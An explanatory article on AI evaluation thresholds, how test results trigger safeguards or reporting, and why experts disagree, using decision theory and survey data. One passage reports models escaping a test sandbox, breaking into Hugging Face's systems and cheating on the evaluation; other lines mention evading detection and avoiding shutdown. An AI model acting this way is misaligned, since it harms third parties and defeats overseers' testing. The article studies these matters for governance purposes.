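# Disagreement over when an AI evaluation result is alarming and who must be told

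## What is an alarm threshold for an AI evaluation, and what happens when it is crossed?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them, before release and often during training, for abilities and behaviour that could lead to serious harm. An alarm threshold is a test result, or a judgement based on several results, at which somebody has agreed in advance to act, by looking more closely, adding safeguards, holding the model back or warning people outside the company. Developers write most of these thresholds for their own models, and lawmakers in the European Union and California now expect developers to have them. Outside researchers or the public may use different thresholds, so a result that alarms one group can seem routine to another. Whether anyone outside the company hears about the result may depend on a separate rule that has little to do with how alarming it is.

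### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The cheapest are automated sets of questions with known answers, and the most demanding involve people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of large developers, describes three designs. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, they look for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe an attacker must have to cause real harm. In a threat simulation, novices work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift", which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with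 the model than with other tools.

A capability result is a finding about what a model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from biology. Non-experts who used a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This finding covers only the writing of protocols. In a trial where 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the stages of that work.

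A behaviour result is a finding about what a model did unprompted or against its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The episode was also evidence of hacking skill, which OpenAI had set out to measure, so one event can supply both kinds of result.

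Developers define most of their thresholds by capability, and even thresholds meant to address misbehaviour tend to describe an ability to misbehave. For example, the middle tier for loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model that can reliably evade detection, whether or not it is inclined to. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. xAI (2026), by contrast, separates "dual-use capabilities", such as offensive hacking, from "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive the user.

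### Kinds of threshold

The crudest threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can forecast the number of operations before training starts. But computation is a poor guide to danger, because a small model can have a harmful skill and a very large one may have none. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

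A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says extra safeguards are necessary. In a typical example, a model reaches OpenAI's tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Ability is easier to test than danger, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies capability thresholds as the most common type in company policies. But they don't measure how many people want to misuse an ability, what other resources those people have, or how well society has prepared, all of which also affect how much harm follows.

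A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. That chance is hard to estimate because there is almost no record of AI accidents. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it pairs this with "foreseeable and material" risk rather than a numerical probability.

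Some developers base their thresholds on outcomes instead. Meta, for instance, describes catastrophes it wants to prevent, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable a step towards one.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that someone considers unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe three bands of risk. The top band is unacceptable under any circumstances, the middle band is acceptable if the company takes specific measures, and the lowest band needs none. Most thresholds in company policies belong to the middle band. Crossing one means the company needs better protection, and the model is ruled out only if that protection fails.

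Two companies can also use the phrase "capability threshold" for different measurements. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so they concern what the model could do without its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's lowest level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "Low", which includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. Developers usually train models to refuse such questions, so refusal is a safeguard. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it could be above Google's threshold and, on that wording, at Microsoft's "Low" level.

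xAI went further in 2025. Its criterion for release, which the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reproduces, was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is a measure of the safeguard, and a model could satisfy it with any amount of underlying ability. The names do not help either: OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds, because it defined them by ability and not by likelihood and severity of harm.

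The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two thresholds that apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", applies to the model without additional safeguards. If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and then checks the safeguarded model against the second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold". Anyone comparing two companies' announcements needs to know which threshold each company means when it says its model has or has not crossed one.

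### From a test score to a warning

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Its staff decide that a score of 60% on a set of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions would call for a closer look. The model then scores 68%. The company and its numbers are invented, but the rules come from published frameworks.

The 60% mark is an alert threshold. Developers set it below the level that worries them because they test at intervals and models improve in between. Google uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI treats tests of this sort as proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. Because a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, the company whose model crossed the 60%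 mark calls in biologists and runs a trial with novices. If these had shown that the model was far from the critical level and the risk was acceptable, Google's rules would have allowed the company to reset the alert threshold.

In the example, the trial result is ambiguous because novices with the model did better, but there were few of them. Someone has to judge whether the model has reached the capability threshold. OpenAI describes this as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold because it could not rule that out. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation (testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability) as a lower bound on that ability, since later users may get more out of the model than the testers did.

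The invented company takes the same cautious view, so it reaches an action threshold, the point at which it must add safeguards, restrict the model or stop. It trains the model to refuse dangerous questions, installs filters and tightens security around the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. Managers then weigh the remaining risk. Under Google's framework, they could consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company plans to release the model, and whether other public models already offer the same ability with few protections. They decide the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company starts selling the model.

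The reporting threshold is the point at which a developer must tell someone outside the company, which is a separate decision. Google "aims" to inform government authorities if a model has reached a critical level *and* poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The invented model has reached the level, but its managers consider the risk mitigated, so a clause like Google's would not apply. A government might still learn of the 68% and the ambiguous trial another way, perhaps through a legal duty to report or the system card, which is the report developers publish with a new model. Conversely, a model that stays below every alert threshold can still do something, in a test or after release, that the law requires its developer to report.

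Different people can make these decisions. Testers read the scores, and the Frontier Model Forum favours some separation between them and the team building the model, to keep the testing objective. AiNews reported that under the 2025 revision of OpenAI's policy, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, and company leadership makes the final decision. Lawyers or compliance staff who saw none of the tests may decide whether the result must be reported. By then, an ambiguous trial may have been reduced to a one-line summary that the threshold was reached and the safeguards are adequate.

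### Who can be told, and what they can do about it

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what companies should disclose before a training run begins. Most test results come later, but much of the reasoning still applies, especially the point that a warning is useful only if the recipient can act on it.

Of the parties a company might notify, the board of directors is the closest and has the most direct power over its managers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto or need to give permission before the company proceeds.

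Outside evaluators can repeat a test, try harder to draw out the ability, or find that the company's trial was too small to support a conclusion. They need access and time to do this. Belfield wants companies to state in advance which external bodies they have contracted, with what resources, and how many weeks or months those bodies will have.

With notice, governments can prepare for a capability even if they cannot prevent it. A national cyber agency can help protect a company's computers from espionage, and police can plan for criminal misuse. Officials can also check a developer's forecast against the planned computation, training time and data. Belfield argues that they should ask questions if these all point to a much stronger model than the company predicts.

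Other developers can look for the same problem in their own models. But learning that a rival has crossed a threshold without adequate protection can also lead some of them to loosen their own safeguards, which depend partly on what rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey found that OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its requirements, under several conditions, if a competitor had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. Anthropic's policy had a related provision. Private exchanges between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, which Belfield would reduce by passing the information through a third party or a government.

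Finally, the public includes the schools, job centres and independent researchers who will have to deal with the model's effects or want to check its developer's promises. It also includes attackers, so Belfield proposes that developers state publicly that their security measures are sufficient but share the details only with trusted recipients such as the home government. Commercial secrecy is harder to settle, because a forecast of a model's capability helps society prepare but also lets competitors see what is coming. Belfield leaves that trade-off to be judged case by case.

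### How thresholds entered policy

The first company policies built on thresholds appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR had proposed the idea earlier that year. Such policies became an international expectation on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

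*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, centers on a promise by each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", monitor how close its models come to them, and explain how it chose them. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This is not quite a red line, because the company could still proceed if safeguards kept the risk low enough.

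The text let companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, which is why the thresholds described above vary. The companies promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The commitments were voluntary and set no deadline for telling a government that a model had crossed a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

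By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, which set out a developer's thresholds and its responses to them. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Thresholds have since become part of regulation as well. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may also include the model's propensities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) issued its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit the Code and SB 53.

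Both texts still leave the developer to set the threshold, so the quality of the company documents matters more than when they were voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

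## Why do people who read the same result disagree about whether it is alarming?

Clearer company documents would make decisions easier to predict but would not end arguments over individual results. Two people can accept the same test score, trust that the testers were honest, and still disagree about whether anyone should act on it. They may differ on how bad a mistake would be, how likely danger was before the test, how much the test reveals, or what to compare the model with. Doctors and engineers have long used a simple piece of decision theory that helps separate these disagreements.

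### The alarm rule

Suppose a model is either dangerous in some particular way or safe, and someone has to decide whether to raise the alarm. If the model is dangerous, raising the alarm is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If it is safe, raising the alarm is a false alarm, and staying silent is correct and does no harm.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Silence has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

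(1 − p) × F < p × M

p > F / (F + M)

An alarm rule sets the probability at which to act by comparing how bad a missed problem is with how bad a false alarm is. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) applies this rule to a warning system in a car. If an unnoticed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the warning should sound once the chance of a collision passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. In medicine, the rule gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. The rule can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the threshold they use. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at 5%, and so acts as if an untreated disease were 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

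Only the ratio of M to F matters, so nobody needs to put a dollar value on a catastrophe to use the rule. But M is easy to misread. In the medical version, M is the harm that treatment would prevent, which may be much less than the disease's total harm. Likewise, for an AI model, M is only the harm that people would avert by acting on the alarm. If the available safeguards would stop half the harm, someone who began with a ratio of 20 should use 10 instead, and wait for a probability of 9% rather than 4.8%.

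How probable a danger must be before someone finds a result alarming depends on what action would follow. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. For an AI company, a second round of tests is cheap, while halting a release loses revenue and deprives users of whatever benefit the model would have given them. So one person can consistently want more tests when the probability of danger is 2% and a halt only when it reaches 30%.

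### A worked example

In an invented example, 5% of models like the one under test are dangerous. The test flags 80% of dangerous models (its hit rate) and 10% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 such models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. Of the 865 unflagged models, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%.

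| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Limit | Before the test (5%) | After a positive test (30%) | After a negative test (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Alarm | Alarm | Silence |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

All three people accept the 5%, the error rates and the arithmetic. After a positive test, the person with a ratio of 20 raises the alarm and the person with a ratio of 2 does not. After a negative test, the person with a ratio of 100 still raises it. The test can change the decision of only the person in the middle row, who was barely alarmed beforehand and can stand down if the result is negative. With these error rates, a single test can change a person's decision only if their ratio is between about 2.4 and 85. People outside that range are applying the same rule, but they will look stubborn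 to the others.

### What a mistake would cost

Medical researchers have measured how much such ratios differ. In *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) interviewed 242 physicians about patients who seem to have tuberculosis but whose sputum test is negative. The median physician rated a missed case three times as bad as treating a healthy person, which puts the limit for treatment at a 25% chance of tuberculosis. The median ratio was 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan and 1.4 in Bangladesh, which would put the limits at 11%, 33% and 42%. On those weights, a patient with a 30% chance of tuberculosis should be treated in India but not in the other two countries.

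The physicians' gut ratings did not match their own beliefs about the disease and its treatment. The median limit was 25%, but when the researchers applied the rule to the physicians' own estimates of death and illness, the limit came out at about 3%. Factual mistakes do not explain this gap. The physicians did overestimate the risk of dying from the treatment, at 0.7% compared with 0.09% in the medical literature, but the limit based on their estimates was lower than the 6% that published figures give.

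With AI models, false alarms and missed dangers also harm different people. The developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through delay and lost sales. If the model does help someone carry out an attack, most of the victims will be outsiders. A company and a member of the public could have identical values and still weigh the two errors differently, if each counts mainly their own losses. Officials who pass on warnings have a different concern, since repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore the next warning.

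Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the scientists who run a test should weigh the consequences of a mistake. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they cannot avoid it, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. The same test of a vaccine might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, so no single verdict can serve every user. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that scientists who settle on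 a probability are already accepting a hypothesis about the evidence.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful for system cards, even if Rudner was right that it can't remove values entirely. A statement that a model "has not reached the threshold" depends partly on the company's view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. A reader who weighs those mistakes differently needs the scores, the test's error rates and some estimate of the probability that the model has reached the threshold.

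### What people believed before the test

In the worked example, the test flags dangerous models eight times as often as safe ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous ends at 30%, someone who starts at 20% ends at 67%, and a sceptic who starts at 0.1% ends at 0.8%. If all three think a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, only the sceptic stays quiet.

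Prior beliefs about AI differ by much more than this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. These general beliefs probably influence how people read an ambiguous trial, although a person's prior for one model and one kind of weapon could be quite different.

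*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that they differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and less over morals. METR (2025) describes a similar problem with tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Even with a measurement, some experts expect economically transformative acceleration, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

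### How much the test reveals

People also disagree about a test's error rates. Suppose a critic thinks the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities, so that the hit rate was 40% rather than 80%. A negative result would then leave the probability of danger at 3.4%, nearly three times the figure in the worked example. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this kind of criticism. Companies generally don't test versions of their models specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, so they may underestimate what a determined user could get out of them.

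A critic of a positive result can object that the test was too easy, since most tests are proxies for a harder real task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the specific pieces of code that contain the planted flaws, which a real attacker would not be given. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, but both cost more to run.

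Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats poor performance on proxy tasks as evidence that a model cannot cause the corresponding harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind this kind of argument. One is that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that weaker, precursor abilities will appear in tests before the dangerous ones arrive. Someone who rejects either premise will find a result that shows no dangerous ability much less reassuring than the developer does.

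Lowering the score that counts as a positive catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) illustrates this trade-off with spectral line analysis, where requiring decisive evidence kept false alarms rare but cut the chance of a hit to below 40%.

### What to compare the model with

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with a new model's help. The success rate is 10% with only a search engine, 27% with last year's public model, and 60% with a human expert beside them. One reader can report that the new model triples the success rate, another that it adds three percentage points, and a third that it is half as useful as an expert.

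Someone deciding whether to withhold the new model has good reason to compare it with last year's model. Attackers can already get last year's model, so withholding the new one would prevent only the extra three points of harm. But if every developer reasons this way, ten releases can each add three points without alarming anybody. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, shows the total change across releases.

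The conditions of a comparison also affect how alarming its result seems. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute found that leading models matched biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up online. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organisation, tested models on troubleshooting laboratory protocols and found them well below PhD level. Only the human participants in FutureHouse's test could use tools, so a reader could reasonably attribute some of the gap to the models' lack of them.

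### Who has to prove what

Some people think a developer should act when tests show danger, and others think it should act unless tests exclude danger. In the worked example, the person with a ratio of 2 takes the first view and wants more than one positive test before acting, while the person with a ratio of 100 takes the second and wants more than one negative test before relaxing. To that extent, where people place the burden of proof depends on how harmful they think each kind of mistake would be.

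Who has the burden of proof also determines what happens when the evidence is poor. A test that flags dangerous and safe models equally often provides no evidence either way. After such a test, the company can release the model if critics must show that it is dangerous, but not if the company must show that it is safe. A company therefore has little reason to pay for good tests when the burden is on critics, and a strong reason when the burden is its own.

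The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Righetti wants tests realistic enough that a positive result would justify even a pause in development. The hypothetical example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a virus, some with an AI model and some without. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) object to requiring proof of danger, arguing that policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities allow scaling to continue until the risks are already real. They would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) develops this idea by having regulators set the limits that developers must show they meet.

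There is also a legal argument for this position. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, in a case about French nuclear tests. When damage may be irreversible and the party threatening it holds most of the information, it makes sense for that party to carry the burden of proof. AI developers know far more about their models than anyone else.

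Nobody can fully meet the burden of proving safety. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also favours a precautionary burden of proof, but accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe. A literal demand for proof would therefore block every model, including harmless ones. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, suggest an intermediate procedure. Testing starts with less demanding methods and moves to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk, until evaluators have enough confidence in their estimate. They hold that deciding how much confidence is enough remains partly a normative judgement.

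People also act on doubt much more easily when doing so requires little of them. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out, but it responded by adding safeguards. A company that had to stop training whenever it could not rule out danger would probably be less willing to apply the same standard.

### What more data can settle

More data helps most with disputes about the test itself. Testers can try harder to elicit an ability, run a larger trial, or check whether benchmark scores predict what novices do in a laboratory. Data can also correct factual errors about harms, like the physicians' estimate of deaths from treatment, and supply missing results for each baseline. It can't determine how many delayed products would be as bad as one attack, which baseline a company should answer for, or who should carry the burden of proof.

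Disagreements that come from prior beliefs are harder to resolve. In theory, prior beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates. Three independent positive results from the test in the worked example would take the sceptic from 0.1% to 34%, and the person who began at 5% to 96%. But three runs of one benchmark share its flaws, so they are weaker evidence than three independent tests. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a study in which sceptics and people concerned about AI catastrophe looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

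For rare harms, there may never be enough ordinary data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what a developer learns when a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, assuming that a dangerous model would give them twice as often as a safe one. If the dangerous model's rate is 1 in 100, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 0.4%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability falls only to 3.9%. At that rate, Kaur's formula requires about 3,300 clean answers to satisfy the person with a ratio of 100, and ten times as many if the harm is ten times rarer. This assumes that the trials are independent, which may not be true if a model recognises that it is being tested.

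A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones would help more than a longer test. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. If it draws harmful output from 90% of both, a clean run provides no evidence that the model is safe, even though the procedure still works on 90% of dangerous models.

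Setting the threshold early can help when data can't settle the disagreement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on it while they are designing the test. They may still disagree at that stage, but nobody yet knows which threshold would give the verdict they prefer.

### How gaps in testing delay an alarm

The examples so far assume that a test exists for the level of danger that matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing is limited or missing at some levels. They place all danger on one scale and give each level a "test sensitivity", the rate at which tests detect that an AI model has reached it. They assume that tests never produce false alarms, so the evaluators' estimate, which is the highest level any test detects, can be too low but never too high.

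Suppose the threshold is at level y\* and the model's true level is y. The probability that nobody has noticed the crossing is:

exp(−total test sensitivity between y\* and y)

The formula does not depend on tests below the threshold. They show that danger is rising, but only tests at or above the threshold can show that a model has crossed it.

Bova and colleagues give an example in which danger is measured from 0 to 10, rises one level per time step and has a threshold at 5. With strong testing that is equally sensitive at every level, evaluators detect the crossing after half a step on average. With a quarter of that sensitivity, the average delay is 1.5 steps and the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%. In a second version, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing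 is then about 10% with the stronger testing and 40% with the weaker. The average delay with the weaker testing falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance of missing the crossing is more than 80% in both cases.

If evaluators concentrate every test above the threshold, they can't see danger approaching and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect competition to make the gap worse, because companies in a hurry to release models have less time to build difficult tests.

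The figures are illustrative, and a "step" is a unit of AI progress that could last a month or a year. The authors considered applying the model to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but found it hard to infer how sensitive those tests are. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers do not fit on one scale, and real tests produce false alarms. Leaving out false alarms matters for anyone choosing a threshold, because a more sensitive test is then always better and the calculation does not include F.

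## What do experts and the public think the thresholds should be?

Where a threshold should be depends partly on what people want, so researchers and pollsters have asked them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed source on expert opinion, and several polls from 2025 and 2026 cover the public. The pollsters rarely used the word "threshold", so comparing the two groups takes some interpretation.

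### The expert survey

Researchers at the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford invited 379 experts to take the survey, and 166 did so in September and October 2024. About 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society. The rest went to AI researchers, including some at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), where 1 is "somewhat agree".

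The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (1.56). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set was almost as popular (1.54). The experts also worried that companies might play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). These concerns help explain why the least popular statement was that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43).

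They didn't want governments to set thresholds alone either (−0.42), and they rejected leaving the job to companies now and handing it to governments later (−1.03). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were neutral about governments setting the outer bounds while companies choose their own thresholds (−0.03), although the EU's Code of Practice divides the work in roughly this way.

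The experts wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that rest on explicit arguments (1.42). They were less sure that thresholds need numbers (0.62). Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that they do, the highest share for any of the 98 statements.

The experts gave less support to more burdensome responses to a crossed threshold. If a model exceeds a capability threshold, they favoured adding safeguards (1.23) more strongly than pausing when the company has no adequate safeguards to add (0.83). One would expect this from the alarm rule.

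### Where the experts disagree

The experts' answers varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute (a mean of 0.28). They agreed that compute should never be the only basis for judging a model's risk unacceptable (1.20), and they moderately supported using it to select models for further scrutiny (0.68). Their disagreement is mostly about whether a compute threshold is worth having as a first filter.

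Experts' answers had the next widest spread on pausing development. The statement that capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause scored only 0.50. Agreement was stronger when the statement specified that adequate safeguards were unavailable, and stronger still (1.27) when it specified that a model had crossed a red line. Many of the experts who hesitated over the first statement therefore probably accept that a pause is sometimes right, but disagree about what should trigger it.

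The experts had no collective view on a strict rule that a company may not deploy a model that exceeds a risk threshold (mean 0.00). Participants rated the statement that such thresholds "should not be part of a strict decision rule" because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. People could disagree because they want a strict rule or because they think the methods are good enough, so the mean is hard to interpret. Support was much stronger for letting risk thresholds inform the decision to deploy (1.22) and for examining a model more closely if it exceeds one (1.49).

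Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The experts supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), but they were neutral on whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds (0.02). Small differences between scores may therefore reflect how people read the statements more than what they believe.

### Whom the experts would tell

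Schuett and colleagues asked, for each of three types of threshold, whether a company should notify particular recipients once a model exceeds it. One of these recipients was an independent public body, and their examples were the EU AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission and an AI safety institute.

| Type of threshold | Board of directors | Independent public body | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
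| Training compute | Not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

Experts' support for disclosure depended more on the type of threshold than on who would be told. Support for telling a government was almost twice as high for red lines as for compute thresholds, while support for telling the board of directors never exceeded support for telling a government by more than 0.16. On average, experts who wanted the board to be told also wanted a government to be told.

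The only statement about telling the public was that companies should make it public if a model exceeds "any thresholds". Its score (0.81) was lower than any score for capability thresholds or red lines. But "any" includes compute thresholds, which a model can exceed without being dangerous, so the experts might have supported publication more strongly for a red line alone.

All these statements concern thresholds that a model has already exceeded. None covers a result just below a threshold, misbehaviour during a test, or how many days a company should be given to report.

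People in the private sector were less keen on telling an independent body when a capability threshold is exceeded. Their mean rating was 0.5, which is weak support, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They were also less convinced that the limitations of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 compared with 1.46). The two gaps may be related, because someone who trusts the company's tests has less reason to want an outsider to check them.

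This comparison relies on only about 25 people from the private sector, 21.6% of the 116 who completed the survey. Not all of them worked for AI developers, since the named participants include people from IBM and the consultancy PwC. The notification gap is plausible, but its size is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.35. If this is the usual 95% interval, comparing the sectors on all 98 statements would produce about five gaps whose intervals exclude zero even if the sectors did not differ.

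### The limits of the survey and the consultation

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds are appropriate, and that their questions may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned the use of thresholds in their written comments, given how poor the methods for measuring risk are. More than 60% of participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Participants answered before California passed SB 53 and before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

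The OECD ran a separate public consultation from July to October 2024, with six open questions on its website that anyone could answer. It advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, and 45 people responded, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker. At least three had also taken the expert survey. The consultation therefore shows what interested specialists think, but provides almost no evidence about the views of the general population.

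The study is useful because participants could make suggestions that a fixed questionnaire could miss. Fourteen participants wanted thresholds that depend on where and how widely people use a system, and five suggested thresholds for economic impact. Both kinds depend on more than what a model can do in a test. For systems that exceed a threshold, 15 participants wanted continuous monitoring and 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability.

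### How much risk the public accepts

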